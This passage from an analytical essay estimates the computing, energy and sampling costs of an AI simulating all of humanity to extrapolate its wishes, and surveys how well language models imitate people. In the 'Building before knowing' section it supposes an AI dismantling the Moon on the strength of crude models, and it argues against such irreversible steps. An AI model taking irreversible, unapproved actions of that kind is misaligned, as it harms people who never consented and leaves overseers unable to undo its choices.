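where C is the total FLOP, g is the yearly growth factor and W is the work the present stock could do in a year, about 1.3 × 10^30 FLOP. With g at 2.5, the reference case would take about 17.6 years and finish in late 2043. The low case, at 10^15 FLOP per subjective second, would finish in 2036, and the electrophysiological one around the end of 2053.

This is surprisingly soon for a calculation that would take today's chips 11 million years, and the reason is exponential growth. Starting early would hardly help, because the chips would do 60% of the work in the final year. Repeating the calculation a hundred times would add only five years, as would running the chips at 1% of peak performance.

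The answer depends heavily on the growth rate, though. If the stock only doubled each year, the reference case would take 23 years. At 50% growth a year it would take 38 years, and at 20% it would take 79.

### Power, chips and spending

Leading AI chips have become about 40% more energy-efficient each year, so if computing power grows 2.5-fold a year, electricity use has to grow about 1.8-fold. At the efficiency of Colossus 2, the March 2026 stock of AI chips would draw about 17 gigawatts at full load, before cooling. At that growth rate, the stock would need as much electricity by about 2035 as the whole world generated in 2024. The chips would then perform about 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP/s. If growth stopped there, the reference case would take another 2,800 years and the low case less than three.

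To finish the reference case in 2043, the chips would need more than 140 times the electricity generated in 2024, even after seventeen more years of efficiency gains.

Shorter-term forecasts fall below the trend. In one scenario that Our World in Data describes, data centres use 3% of the world's electricity in 2030, with AI centres taking about half of that. Continued 2.5-fold growth would probably need around three times as much. AI data centres in the United States could demand 100 gigawatts by the end of the decade. Ostrovsky is fairly optimistic about supply there, because companies that can afford the chips can usually pay for power as well. That argument works while electricity is a small part of the bill and fuel, land and equipment are still available, but it gives little reason to expect a hundredfold increase in world electricity generation.

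Chip production could slow growth sooner. Running everyone in real time at the reference value would take about 500 H100-equivalents per person, or 4.2 trillion in all. TSMC makes nearly all leading AI chips, mostly in Taiwan, and a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the lithography machines that the most advanced factories need. Epoch AI thinks high-bandwidth memory was perhaps the tightest constraint in late 2025. This memory accounts for 63% of the cost of an AI chip's components, according to Epoch AI's *Venkat Somala* page. A brain model needs far more memory per FLOP than a language model, so a memory shortage would affect it even more.

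Part of the past improvement in chip speed came from moving from 32-bit numbers to 8-bit and 4-bit ones, and Epoch AI sees little or no room to go further. A brain model that needs 16-bit numbers doesn't benefit from the gains made by going below 16 bits.

Sustaining 2.5-fold annual growth in computing power would require spending to rise by about 68% a year, because each dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance every year since 2023. Investment in AI data centres, hardware and networking reached 1.4% of US economic output in early 2026, double its earlier share, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers* page. If that investment rose by 68% a year and the economy stayed the same size, it would equal the whole of US output in about eight years. The same page reports that the capital spending of five large cloud companies was on course to exceed their operating cash flow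 in the third quarter of 2026. Companies can borrow for a while, and an analysis of Anthropic's expansion on that page concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle, but borrowing can't sustain the trend for seventeen years.

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) estimated that the largest AI supercomputer of 2030 could have two million chips, cost $200 billion and need 9 gigawatts. If efficiency improves by 40% a year until then, such a machine would perform about 7 × 10^22 FLOP/s, more than all the world's AI chips combined did in March 2026. It would take around six million years to complete the reference case.

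### Could AI speed this up?

All these limits apply to an economy in which people design the chips, build the factories and decide what to spend. An AI capable of extrapolating humanity's volition could presumably do much of that work itself, so present trends may be a poor guide to what it could build. The stock of computers in March 2026 would have to double about 23 times before it could finish the reference case in a year, and each doubling now takes nine months. If automated mines, factories and power plants could double the stock every three months, the whole extrapolation would take about six years.

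AI shows some early signs of speeding up its own development. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* page reports that the value of coding-agent use by OpenAI's researchers has recently been doubling roughly every month. Companies can also build data centres faster than people tend to assume. For example, xAI brought a 140-megawatt one online in 122 days. Ostrovsky cites Epoch AI modelling in which demand for computing keeps growing well beyond 2030 if AI transforms the economy.

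But spending on coding agents reflects how much researchers use AI, and is weak evidence of how fast anyone can build a chip factory. The supply chain can expand only as fast as its slowest part, and several parts involve slow physical work. One of ASML's most advanced chipmaking machines, for example, weighs 165 tons. Even if AI-run research could produce a much better chip design within weeks, people or robots would still have to build the machines that make the chips. The six-year figure also requires the industry to double every three months, more than twenty times in a row, and no one has shown that an industry this complicated can double that fast.

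AI-run research could help sooner by improving the software. A brain simulation that achieves 1% of peak performance leaves a lot of room for better programs, and a hundredfold gain in efficiency would equal five years of hardware growth at the current rate. Finding out which biological details a model can leave out might help even more. If researchers could show that 10^15 FLOP per subjective second is enough, the reduction in required computing would equal seven and a half years of hardware growth.

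## What do the laws of physics allow?

The reference case is well within what the laws of physics allow. If computers got as close as possible to the minimum energy for erasing a bit, modelling 8.3 billion people for 51 years would take about 4 × 10^19 joules, or almost 40% of the electricity the world generated in 2024. Models that include the brain's chemistry would need more power than sunlight delivers to the Earth's surface, unless they ran for longer than 51 years. A model that follows single molecules would need more energy than the Sun releases in its lifetime.

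### The Landauer limit

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing information has a minimum energy cost. Suppose a memory cell holds either 0 or 1, and a computer resets it to 0 whatever it held before. Two possible states have become one, so nobody can tell from the cell what it used to contain. But at the smallest scale the laws of physics never merge two different states into one. As Lloyd (2000), in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, explains, the lost information has to go somewhere, and if it doesn't go into another bit it goes into the random motion of molecules, which is heat. The least heat that erasing one bit can release is

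E = kT ln 2

where T is the temperature in kelvin and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin. At room temperature this comes to about 2.9 × 10^-21 joules.

Computers discard information even when nobody deletes anything. An AND gate takes two bits and outputs 1 only if both are 1. When it outputs 0, the inputs could have been any of three pairs, and an ordinary chip keeps no record of which.

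Present computers use far more energy than the Landauer limit, but published comparisons disagree about how much more. Chattopadhyay, Misra and colleagues (2025), in *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation*, say modern computers use a billion times more. Reilly and Lloyd (2025), in *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers*, give about 10^-16 joules for one operation of a modern transistor, only about 35,000 times the limit. The comparisons probably count different things, since a useful calculation involves many transistors and long wires. At the efficiency of Colossus 2, one FLOP takes as much energy as erasing 150 million bits at the limit.

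Cooling a computer lowers the limit in proportion to its temperature. Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, considers this of limited use because going from 300 to 3 kelvin lowers the limit only by a factor of 100, and the cooling itself takes energy. On Earth, cooling would save no energy overall, since even a perfect refrigerator would use as much energy as was saved to pump the heat back out to room temperature.

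Heat released at the Landauer limit can sometimes be recovered as work. *The Thermodynamic Complexity of Circuits* (Condon, Doty and colleagues, 2026) describes a single particle in a cylinder, where the top half stands for 1 and the bottom half for 0. Pushing a piston down until the particle must be in the bottom half erases the bit. If the piston moves slowly enough, letting it rise slowly again returns all the work. If it moves fast, some of the work can't be recovered. Any computer that has to finish by a deadline will therefore waste some energy beyond the Landauer limit.

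A circuit's layout also affects how much energy it wastes. Condon and colleagues show that a fast, branching circuit that checks whether n random bits are all 1 wastes energy in proportion to n, while a slower chain of gates that checks the bits one after another wastes only a fixed amount, whatever n is.

### The reference case at the limit

Carlsmith notes that each FLOP consists of a series of much simpler steps, and a circuit that multiplies two 16-bit numbers has on the order of a thousand gates. The estimates below assume that each FLOP erases 1,000 bits, so it takes at least 2.9 × 10^-18 joules. But the multiplication as a whole only has to erase about 16 bits, because two 16-bit numbers go in and one comes out. A circuit that erased nothing else would reduce every figure in the table about sixtyfold.

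| Level of detail | Energy for everyone, 51 years (joules) | Comparison | Power per person in real time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons (10^15) | 3.9 × 10^16 | 8 days of the electricity data centres used in 2025 | 0.003 watts |
| Spiking network (10^18) | 3.9 × 10^19 | almost 40% of the world's electricity in 2024 | 2.9 watts |
| Electrophysiology (10^22) | 3.9 × 10^23 | 3,900 years of the world's electricity | 29 kilowatts |
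| Metabolome (10^25) | 3.9 × 10^26 | 1 second of the Sun's output | 29 megawatts |
| Single molecules (10^43) | 3.9 × 10^44 | 3 times the Sun's output over 10 billion years | 2.9 × 10^25 watts |

The data-centre figure of 485 terawatt-hours is an International Energy Agency estimate that Condon and colleagues cite. The solar comparisons use a value of 3.826 × 10^26 watts for the Sun's output, from *Rebuilding the Habitable Zone From the Bottom Up with Computational Zones* (Scharf and Witkowski, 2023).

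In the reference case, modelling a person would take 2.9 watts, compared with about 20 watts for a living brain. If the model simulated the brain down to single molecules, running it for 13 people in real time would use the entire power output of the Sun.

If chips keep becoming 40% more energy-efficient each year, they will reach 2.9 × 10^-18 joules per FLOP in about 35 years. Sandberg extrapolated older data and found that many of his scenarios approached or crossed the Landauer limit after 2050. He concluded that progress would then have to slow, unless computers stopped erasing bits.

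### Computing without erasing

Landauer's limit applies only to steps that lose information. In 1973 Charles Bennett showed that a computer can carry out any calculation in steps that lose none. This is called reversible computing because the computer could in principle run the calculation backwards.

A standard building block is the Toffoli gate, which takes three bits, leaves the first two unchanged, and flips the third if and only if the first two are both 1. If the third bit starts at 0, it ends up as the AND of the other two. Applying the gate a second time restores the original three bits.

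A long calculation made of such gates fills the memory with leftovers. Bennett's solution was to keep them until the answer is ready, copy the answer into blank memory, and run the calculation backwards. This returns the memory that held the leftovers to its starting values without erasing anything, but it doubles the number of steps and requires enough memory to hold the calculation's entire history.

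Brain models are difficult to run reversibly because of the memory required. Suppose an AI models Fred as a spiking network, one subjective millisecond at a time. Each millisecond takes 10^15 FLOP and produces about 10^18 leftover bits, roughly 16 times as many as the model of Fred itself contains. The AI saves Fred's new state, runs the millisecond backwards to clear the leftovers, and erases only his old state. This erases a sixteenth as many bits as erasing the leftovers would, but needs about 17 times as much memory. Doing a whole second at a time would reduce the erasures 16,000-fold and require 16,000 times the memory. More elaborate schemes need less memory but repeat more of the calculation. According to Condon and colleagues, nobody knows whether every computation can be made reversible without a growing overhead in either time or memory.

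A computer that corrects its errors has to erase the information about which errors occurred, so, as Reilly and Lloyd point out, Landauer's limit applies again. For a small error rate ε, each step requires erasing roughly ε log(1/ε) bits, so energy use still grows in proportion to the length of the calculation. But the energy needed can be very small if errors are rare. With one error in ten billion steps, correction would take about 300 million times less energy than erasing a bit at every step. With one error in a thousand, the saving would be less than a hundredfold.

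Reversible machines also have to run slowly to save energy. In Anders Sandberg's *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?*, a machine slowed to 3% of its full speed gives off a thousandth of the heat. About 33 slow machines could do the work of one fast machine using about 3% of the energy. This suits a calculation that can be split into separate parts for each of billions of people, provided somebody can build the extra hardware.

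Researchers have built some reversible devices, but Condon and colleagues say these are not yet ready for widespread use. The energy figures in the table are limits only for computers that erase bits as they go. Nobody has found a firm minimum energy for computers that don't.

### Proposed machines

Eric Drexler's 1992 book *Nanosystems* describes a computer about the size of a sugar cube, the smallest of the machines that writers on this subject usually cite. It would compute with sliding rods a few atoms wide instead of electric currents, and Bostrom gives its speed as 10^21 instructions per second. An instruction usually handles an entire number at once, so it seems fair to count it as one FLOP. One cube could then model 1,000 people in real time at the reference value of R, and 8.3 million cubes, with a total volume of about 8 cubic metres, could model everyone.

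Those 8 cubic metres don't include the cooling or the power supply. If each FLOP erased 1,000 bits, every cube would give off at least 2,900 watts, whereas today's processors produce somewhat less than 100 watts per square centimetre. The cubes would have to be spread out, with coolant flowing between them. Drexler's machine is a worked-out design based on known physics, but nobody has built one or the tools that could assemble it atom by atom.

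The next machine has the mass of a large planet and performs 10^42 operations per second. Bostrom takes this figure from an unpublished manuscript by Robert Bradbury and calls it a rough estimate. Arbital's *Cosmic endowment* gives the same figure for a star surrounded by solar panels, which is more plausible. The Sun's whole output would supply each operation with about 130,000 times the Landauer minimum energy. A planet-sized machine would be hard to cool. If an Earth-sized ball erased 10^42 bits per second and lost heat only through its surface, it would have to be at almost 7,000 kelvin, hotter than the surface of the Sun. A Jupiter-sized ball would still be at about 1,400 kelvin.

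Larger radiators would shed more heat, but pipes and coolant take up space. Sandberg concludes that any planet-sized computer would have to be reversible or consist mostly of storage.

A Dyson sphere is a shell or swarm of collectors that captures most of a star's light. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom estimates that one around a star like the Sun could power about 10^47 operations per second. This follows from dividing the Sun's output by Landauer's limit of 2.9 × 10^-21 joules per bit erasure, which gives 1.3 × 10^47 erasures per second.

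Wright (2023), in *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors*, examines Dyson spheres as computers. He finds little or no computational advantage in nesting shells so that each runs on the waste heat of the one inside it, as Bradbury had imagined. A shell one centimetre thick at the Earth's distance from the Sun would need roughly the mass of the Earth. So far people have put about 0.1 square kilometres of solar panels into orbit. Wright calculates what thermodynamics permits and does not claim to know how anyone would build such a sphere.

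Lloyd calculated how fast one kilogram of matter could possibly compute. In quantum mechanics, a system with average energy E needs at least πħ/2E of time to change into a clearly different state, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. It can therefore perform at most 2E/πħ operations per second. If all the energy in a kilogram of matter, E = mc^2, went into computing, the limit would be 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second. The limit doesn't depend on the computer's design, because dividing the energy among more gates makes each gate proportionally slower.

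This limit concerns the energy a computer contains, while Landauer's concerns the energy it gives off. If Lloyd's kilogram erased a bit with every operation, it would radiate as much power as 4,000 Suns, so its computation would have to be almost perfectly reversible. It would also run at about a billion kelvin. Lloyd says there is "no guarantee that these limits will ever be attained", partly because his machine needs complete control over the state of all its matter.

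*Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing* argues for bounds a thousand times lower than Lloyd's for parallel computing and a billion times lower for serial computing. It gives about 10^39 operations per second for a more realistic one-kilogram computer that stores its bits in atomic nuclei. That computer could still complete the reference case in about 13 seconds if it hardly ever erased anything.

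Black holes come up in this literature as the densest possible computers. Reilly and Lloyd now think programming one may be physically intractable, because even a very small black hole would produce more errors than it has room to store.

### From operations to FLOP

Bostrom's 10^47 operations per second are bit erasures, so counting them as FLOP would overstate the machine's computing power. At 1,000 erasures per FLOP, a Dyson sphere would perform about 1.3 × 10^44 FLOP/s. The estimates for the planet-mass computer and Lloyd's one-kilogram computer need the same correction, because their "operations" are also closer to single logic steps than to multiplications.

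The table gives the time each machine would take to model 8.3 billion people for 51 years, after this conversion.

| Level of detail | Drexler's cube (10^21 FLOP/s) | Planet-mass computer (10^39) | Dyson sphere (1.3 × 10^44) | Lloyd's kilogram (5.4 × 10^47) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons | 420,000 years | 13 microseconds | 10^-10 seconds | 2.5 × 10^-14 seconds |
| Spiking network | 420 million years | 13 milliseconds | 10^-7 seconds | 2.5 × 10^-11 seconds |
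| Electrophysiology | 4.2 × 10^12 years | 2.2 minutes | 1 millisecond | 2.5 × 10^-7 seconds |
| Metabolome | 4.2 × 10^15 years | 37 hours | 1 second | 0.25 milliseconds |
| Distribution of protein complexes | 4.2 × 10^20 years | 420 years | 28 hours | 25 seconds |
| Single molecules | 4.2 × 10^33 years | 4.2 × 10^15 years | 32 billion years | 7.8 million years |

Many of the shorter times are results of arithmetic rather than realistic run times. For example, Lloyd's one-litre computer would finish the reference case in 2.5 × 10^-11 seconds, but light travels only about 7 millimetres in that time, so a signal could not cross the computer even once.

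Lloyd's kilogram would also run out of memory. It could store about 10^31 bits, but the models would need almost seven times that at the level of protein complexes and two million times that for single molecules. Memory is less of a problem for the reference case. At 10^25 bits per kilogram, or roughly one bit per atomic nucleus, everyone's spiking networks would fit into about 50 kilograms.

The largest figure in this literature covers all the stars that a civilisation from Earth could reach. *Superintelligence 8*, a guide to a chapter of Bostrom's book, gives his estimate as at least 10^85 operations, or 10^58 emulated human lives. Arbital's figure of about 4 × 10^20 reachable stars leads to a similar total. If each star powered a Dyson sphere for ten billion years, together they would allow 1.7 × 10^85 bit erasures.

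If each FLOP takes 1,000 erasures, 10^85 operations amount to 10^82 FLOP. Dividing the 10^85 operations among 10^58 lives gives each life 10^27, which is about what a century takes at the reference value of R if every operation is a full FLOP. Applying the conversion reduces the number of lives to around 10^55, which doesn't affect Bostrom's argument that the future could be enormous. The 10^82 FLOP would also be enough to simulate everyone at the level of single molecules almost 10^20 times.

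### Where full fidelity stops being affordable

The sunlight that the Earth's surface absorbs could power electrophysiological models, but not models that include the brain's chemistry (the metabolome). Spread over 51 years, the reference case needs an average of 24 gigawatts, about as much as two dozen large power stations produce. Electrophysiological models would need 240,000 gigawatts, which is about 75 times the world's electricity generation but only a quarter of one percent of the sunlight that the surface absorbs. Metabolome models would need more than twice that sunlight.

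The multiplier k slightly changes what is feasible. The earlier total of 2.4 × 10^40 FLOP, which allowed for repeated runs and the modelled people's own computers, would take about 700 years of the world's electricity. That is far too much for today's economy but well within what sunlight supplies.

The limit is much higher beyond Earth. With the Sun's whole output for one year, an AI could use about 3 × 10^32 FLOP per subjective second for each person. Every level of detail in the 2008 roadmap except single molecules needs less than this, and most need far less. No single star could power a simulation at the level of single molecules, and finishing one in 51 years would take more than 600 million stars. The people modelled at different stars would then wait years for each other's messages.

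If reversible computers never work, energy rules out only the most extreme level of detail. But getting near these limits would take an industry that nobody knows how to build.

### Speed and distance

An AI with a powerful enough machine might try to get the answer quickly. Running 51 subjective years in one day means running them about 18,600 times faster than real time. Signals inside the machine can't travel faster than light, so every signal delay becomes about 18,600 times as long in the modelled people's time.

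Light takes 0.04 seconds to cross a machine the size of the Earth, which would feel like 13 minutes to the people being modelled. It takes almost 17 minutes, or seven subjective months, to cross a sphere as wide as the Earth's orbit. A sphere large enough to stay at room temperature would be about 1.7 times as wide as that, and a message would take a subjective year to cross it.

Fred and Steve could not hold a conversation from opposite sides of either machine. On the Earth-sized one, they could send each other emails. On the orbital one, a question and its answer would take 14 months, so they could manage about 43 exchanges in 51 years. These people are supposed to grow up together, but ideas would spread slowly, as they did in the age of sailing ships, and distant communities might drift apart only because of where the AI happened to put them.

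The hardware for one person must also fit within about 16 metres if signals have to cross the spiking network within a subjective millisecond.

A fast machine must be compact, but it also produces heat faster and so needs more surface for cooling. Suppose any two people must be able to talk naturally, with a delay of at most a tenth of a subjective second in each direction. If the machine is a ball that erases 1,000 bits per FLOP and cools through its surface at room temperature, the reference case can run at most about 380 times faster than real time. The ball would be 80 kilometres across and the run would take seven weeks. The shortest run would take about three years with electrophysiological models, and 29 years on a ball wider than the Earth if the models included the brain's chemistry.

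Separate radiators, hotter surfaces or reversible computing would shorten these times. The AI could also use neighbouring parts of the computer to model people who often talk to each other. Sandberg's essay describes large computers of this kind, in which small groups of parts stay synchronised and the groups exchange messages more slowly. Most people spend most of their time with a small circle, so this arrangement might distort their lives very little. It would work less well for a public debate among all of humanity.

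The simplest remedy is patience. In real time, nobody on an Earth-sized machine would notice the delay.

### Building before knowing

If only a very detailed brain model could capture how people reflect, the AI would have to build an enormous machine before it could find out what humanity wants. People might not want that machine built, because they want to preserve the Moon, the night sky or an untouched asteroid, or because they object to any AI controlling so much industry.

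The amount of material needed for solar collectors depends on the level of detail modelled. The reference case would not require dismantling any planets. To finish in one year with the brain's chemistry included, the AI would need 1.2 × 10^19 watts. Based on Wright's figure, collectors a centimetre thick, orbiting at the Earth's distance from the Sun, would then take about as much material as an asteroid 50 kilometres across. Modelling protein complexes would take about a quarter of the Moon's mass, and a hundred runs at that level would take a third of the Earth's.

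Yudkowsky answers the more general objection that an AI needs a good account of what people want before it can work out a better one, though he does not discuss giant computers in this connection. He agrees that "one cannot bootstrap from a vacuum", but says the first extrapolation only has to be satisfactory, because its main purpose is to work out what procedure people would want next. He suggests that an approximate extrapolation, with honest error margins, might be enough to write its successor.

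For hardware, this means the AI would start with rough models on the computers it already had. It would use them to estimate whether people, on reflection, would want it to build a larger machine for a better answer, and if so, where and out of what. It could then use the larger machine to make the same decision about the next one. At each stage, the AI would need to get only one fairly narrow question right, which is easier than settling the future of humanity.

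But the first stage might be wrong in a way that favours expansion. If crude models understate how much people would mind losing the Moon, the AI would dismantle it and then learn from better models that it shouldn't have. More computing power can correct a mistaken belief about what people want, but the Moon would be hard to rebuild. Yudkowsky thought that a first procedure should not begin with irreversible steps. He meant rules that later rounds could not undo, but the principle applies at least as well to dismantling a planet.

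His preference for warnings over positive advice would help here, and so would his rule that the AI should hold back when the extrapolation is too uncertain. An AI that followed both would probably wait, or use only a small asteroid and run the simulation for longer. For a simulation at the level of the brain's chemistry, taking a century instead of a year would reduce the collectors needed a hundredfold.

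The reply is still awkward, because a rough extrapolation that is reliable enough to authorise taking apart a moon may also be reliable enough for most of what CEV was supposed to decide. The AI would then hardly need the giant machine. If the extrapolation isn't reliable enough to authorise taking apart a moon, the AI has no permission to build the machine.

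## How much can be saved by modelling fewer people or using simpler models?

Modelling a random sample of about 2,650 people would reduce the computation in the reference case from 1.3 × 10^37 FLOP to 4.3 × 10^30. Imitating everyone with language models instead would reduce it to about 1.3 × 10^31. The world's AI chips, running at full rated speed, could do either calculation within about eleven years. But a sample can miss small groups with strong wishes, and nobody has tested whether a language model imitating a person would produce the same changes of view that years of reflection would produce in that person.

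### Sampling

Yudkowsky's example of a good enough answer was 99% confidence that between 78% and 82% of the population would agree on something. Pollsters get this kind of precision from random samples. If a share p of the population would agree, estimating p to within a margin e takes a sample of

n = z² × p(1 − p) / e²

where z is 2.576 for 99% confidence. With p = 0.8 and e = 0.02, this gives 2.576² × 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.02², or about 2,650 people. The size of the population doesn't appear in the formula, so 2,650 people are enough for 8.3 billion just as they are for a large city.

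An extrapolation has to settle many questions, but this adds little to the number of people the AI must model. To be 99% sure that its estimates for a thousand propositions like this one are all within two points, the AI would need about 7,800 people.

The formula covers only random sampling error. Yudkowsky was describing confidence about what a perfect extrapolation would show, so his margin also has to allow for errors in the models. If the models make people five points too agreeable on average, a larger sample will reduce the sampling error but leave that bias in place.

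### Small groups and strong feelings

A random sample of 2,650 people has a 73% chance of including nobody from a group of one million. The AI could fix this by sampling each group separately. Taking 2,650 speakers of each of the world's roughly 7,000 languages would mean modelling at most 18.6 million people, still about 450 times fewer than everyone. But somebody has to choose the groups beforehand, and people who would come to share an unusual view after decades of reflection may have nothing in common today.

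Small groups matter most when they would give a warning, because CEV gives warnings extra weight. Yudkowsky required the least agreement for warnings that rule out only a narrow range of futures. If one person in a million would foresee a particular disaster, the AI would need to sample three million people to have a 95% chance of including at least one of them.

Strength of feeling causes a similar problem, because CEV doesn't count every preference equally. Suppose one person in 10,000 would care about some question 10,000 times as much as anyone else. If the AI added up the strengths of feeling, these people would together carry as much weight as the rest of humanity, yet a sample of 2,650 would have a 77% chance of missing them all. Measuring their share of the total weight to within two percentage points would take a sample of about 10 million. Capping how much one person's feelings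 can count would make a small sample safer, but choosing the cap is a moral decision.

### The company of a sample

The people in the sample also need somebody to grow up with. If the AI put all 2,650 of them in one place, they would be a large village of strangers, most of whom couldn't understand their neighbours. Fred would lose his family and everyone he used to argue with. After 51 years, the AI would know what such a village wants, which might differ from what all living humans would want.

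The choice of whom each simulated person interacts with can easily affect the result more than sampling error does. In *Modeling Earth-Scale Human-Like Societies with One Billion Agents*, Guan, He and colleagues (2025) placed the same 1,000 people, simulated by a language model, in six social networks. After 20 simulated days, 33–39% of them were sceptical about the question under discussion in the networks where people had few contacts, and 49–64% in those where they had many. Real people might react less strongly, but a shift a fifth as large would exceed Yudkowsky's margin.

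The AI could sample whole communities, so that people are modelled alongside more of those they actually live among. Because neighbours tend to think alike, the sample would have to grow by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of people in each community and ρ measures how alike their opinions are. With communities of 1,000 and a ρ of 0.1, the AI would need about 268 communities, or 268,000 people, and 4.3 × 10^32 FLOP. These people would still have no contact with anyone outside their community, which is a serious omission because they are supposed to grow up with the rest of humanity.

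Another option is to model the sample in detail and surround it with imitations of everyone else that need little compute. This would also suit the repeated runs needed to measure spread. If the share of people who agree varies between histories by ten percentage points, 200 histories would be precise enough, each with a different hundred people modelled in detail. Those detailed models would take about 3.2 × 10^31 FLOP. But the hundred people in each history would spend 51 years talking mostly to imitations, and would pick up the imitations' errors.

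### The people left out

Someone outside the sample could object that the AI never tried to find out what they wanted. A random draw does give everyone the same chance of being included, about one in three million, and societies accept something similar when a jury decides a case for people who aren't on it. That seems a reasonable defence when the question concerns everybody. Yudkowsky at one point imagined CEV choosing a small set of background rules for the world and leaving the details of people's lives alone. A sample could be enough to choose those rules, but it couldn't tell the AI what a particular person outside it would want.

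Yudkowsky also hoped to avoid giving people a reason to fight over the starting conditions. Modelling only a sample of people gives them one, because whoever runs the draw could repeat it until they like the result. A public lottery would reduce this risk. Yudkowsky joked about rolling thirteen dice to set the AI's random numbers.

### Language models as stand-ins

The obvious surrogate model today is a large language model. It produces text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and each token takes about 2 FLOP for every parameter the model uses. A model with 10^11 active parameters that produces five tokens per subjective second therefore needs 10^12 FLOP/s, a millionth of the reference value. Five tokens per second is a little faster than continuous speech, so this rate allows for some unspoken thought.

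Over 51 years, each person would produce 8 billion tokens, far more than present models can process at once. The system would have to summarise the person's past or keep training the model on it. Training takes about three times as much computing per token as producing text, so training on everything once would raise the total to about 5.3 × 10^31 FLOP, still 250,000 times less than the reference case.

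The most careful test of such models is *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024, revised November 2026). An AI interviewer talked with 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their lives and opinions. The participants also answered surveys and played economic games for real money, and did both again two weeks later. The researchers gave a leading language model what each person had said, leaving out the answers they wanted to predict, and told it to respond as that person. The table shows how often the predictions matched people's answers on the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes.

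| Basis of the prediction | Matching answers |
|---|---|
| Everyone gives the most common answer | 59.3% |
| Age, sex, race, politics and similar facts | 60.4% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and surveys | 72.8% |
| Interview and surveys, with a smaller model trained on other participants' answers | 75.2% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% |

*Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) reports that an earlier version of the interview-based agents matched people's answers 85% as consistently as people matched their own. The figure for interviews and surveys together is now 92%. Giving everyone the most common answer scores 75% on the same scale, so interviews and surveys provide about two-thirds of the possible improvement over that baseline. That is still impressive for two hours of conversation and some questionnaires.

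The same models predicted choices in the economic games no better than assuming that everyone makes the average choice. This is worrying because what people will give up for others is a large part of what they value. The simulated people's attitudes also followed their political ideology more closely than real people's did, so an AI that relied on them would overestimate how sharply people divide along ideological lines.

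*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) reports a weaker match between models and people. It compared models of individuals, built from their answers to more than 500 questions, with the same people in 19 new studies on matters such as hiring algorithms and sharing misinformation. Over 164 outcomes, the average correlation between person and model was 0.20. Older language models may explain part of the difference from the results of Park and colleagues. Another likely reason is that survey answers predict other survey answers well but predict reactions to unfamiliar topics less well. People would encounter many unfamiliar topics as they reflected.

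### Simulated populations

Researchers can already simulate very large populations by making each member very simple. Guan and colleagues ran a billion agents, each of which could agree, disagree or be neutral about a statement such as "The Earth is flat". The agents shared 10,000 profiles drawn from an international survey, so each profile stood for about 100,000 agents. A small neural network, trained to copy a language model, handled most of the conversations. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes OASIS, a simulator for up to a million agents, which also reduces computation by not calling a language model for every action. The 500 million personas in *S²-MAS* (2026) are based on 36 facts about each household.

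The billion-agent simulation shows that a precise estimate isn't necessarily accurate. Five runs with different random numbers agreed to within a hundredth of a percent. But on one topic, the small network's estimate of how often agents changed their minds differed by 8.6 percentage points from that of the language model it was copying. Having the agents talk in French instead of Chinese changed the figure by up to 4.7 points. Guan and colleagues advise against treating simulated populations as substitutes for human participants.

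An AI could also predict how groups will answer without modelling individuals. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* describes a system that does this on a laptop. On new questions, about 5% of its predicted answers would have to change to match the real distribution. That error is more than twice Yudkowsky's two points, and it is for predicting opinions people already hold.

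### Do the models change their minds as people do?

An extrapolation depends on how people's views would change, and language models are clearly worse at predicting this. In *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* (Proma, Druckman and colleagues, 2026), twelve models each played 341 people who had rated political statements, seen other people's ratings, and had a chance to revise their own. The models' revisions correlated only weakly with those of the people they played, and eleven of the twelve moved towards other people's ratings more readily than humans did. The models were fairly small and were given only demographic details and personality scores for each person, so larger models with more information about each person might do better.

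But a larger model alone doesn't seem to fix the problem. *Before You Poll with LLMs* (2026) compared models with people who had read balanced arguments. The people became less hostile to the opposing political party, but GPT-5.1 became more hostile when simulating them. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) simulated a real 2017 debate in South Korea about two nuclear reactors, using agents built from the participants' initial survey answers and taken through the same stages. The agents' opinions didn't match the panel's even before the debate began, and the agents gave too little weight to arguments from other participants.

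Ziems, Held and colleagues (2026) ran the longest test of individuals in *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?*. They used a study that had questioned the same Americans six times since 1986, and asked language models to predict each person's 2019 answers from earlier ones. The best model was right 65% of the time. The researchers estimate that another five percentage points would take over 1,000 times as much training computation, and that accuracy would level off at about 77%. The models they tested had up to 70 billion parameters and lacked the later training that turns models into assistants, so the forecast may not hold for the best current systems.

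Whole societies are no easier to model. In *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026) asked four recent models to describe the values of 40 countries at different dates over more than two decades. The models placed most countries near their latest survey results, but several years behind. They captured only part of the change in values and rarely reproduced reversals in its direction.

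None of these tests covers long reflection. Park and colleagues waited two weeks before questioning people again. In the American study, 33 years passed, but the participants spent them living ordinary lives rather than learning everything relevant and thinking it over. The right answers are unknown, because nobody has reflected for 51 years under such conditions. Researchers could partly test this by building models from letters and diaries written in the 1970s and comparing the models' predictions with what the writers believe now. The models would have to contain no information about later history, because otherwise their predictions could just reflect how public opinion changed.

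### False agreement

Simulated people may agree too easily, which is a particular danger for CEV. When Guan and colleagues let 150 agents freely discuss a city on Mars for seven simulated days, the diversity of their views fell by 36%. *Simulating Public Administration Crisis* (2023) warned that agents in long simulations may all start to behave alike. An AI that acts wherever people's wishes agree could mistake this convergence for a human consensus.

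The models' own views may also drift. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) reports that the opinions models state can shift after they debate, read or do research. People's opinions shift this way too, and an extrapolation is supposed to capture that, but we have no reason to expect a model playing Fred to drift in the direction Fred would. Small errors of this kind may grow over a long reflection.

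### What a diary leaves out

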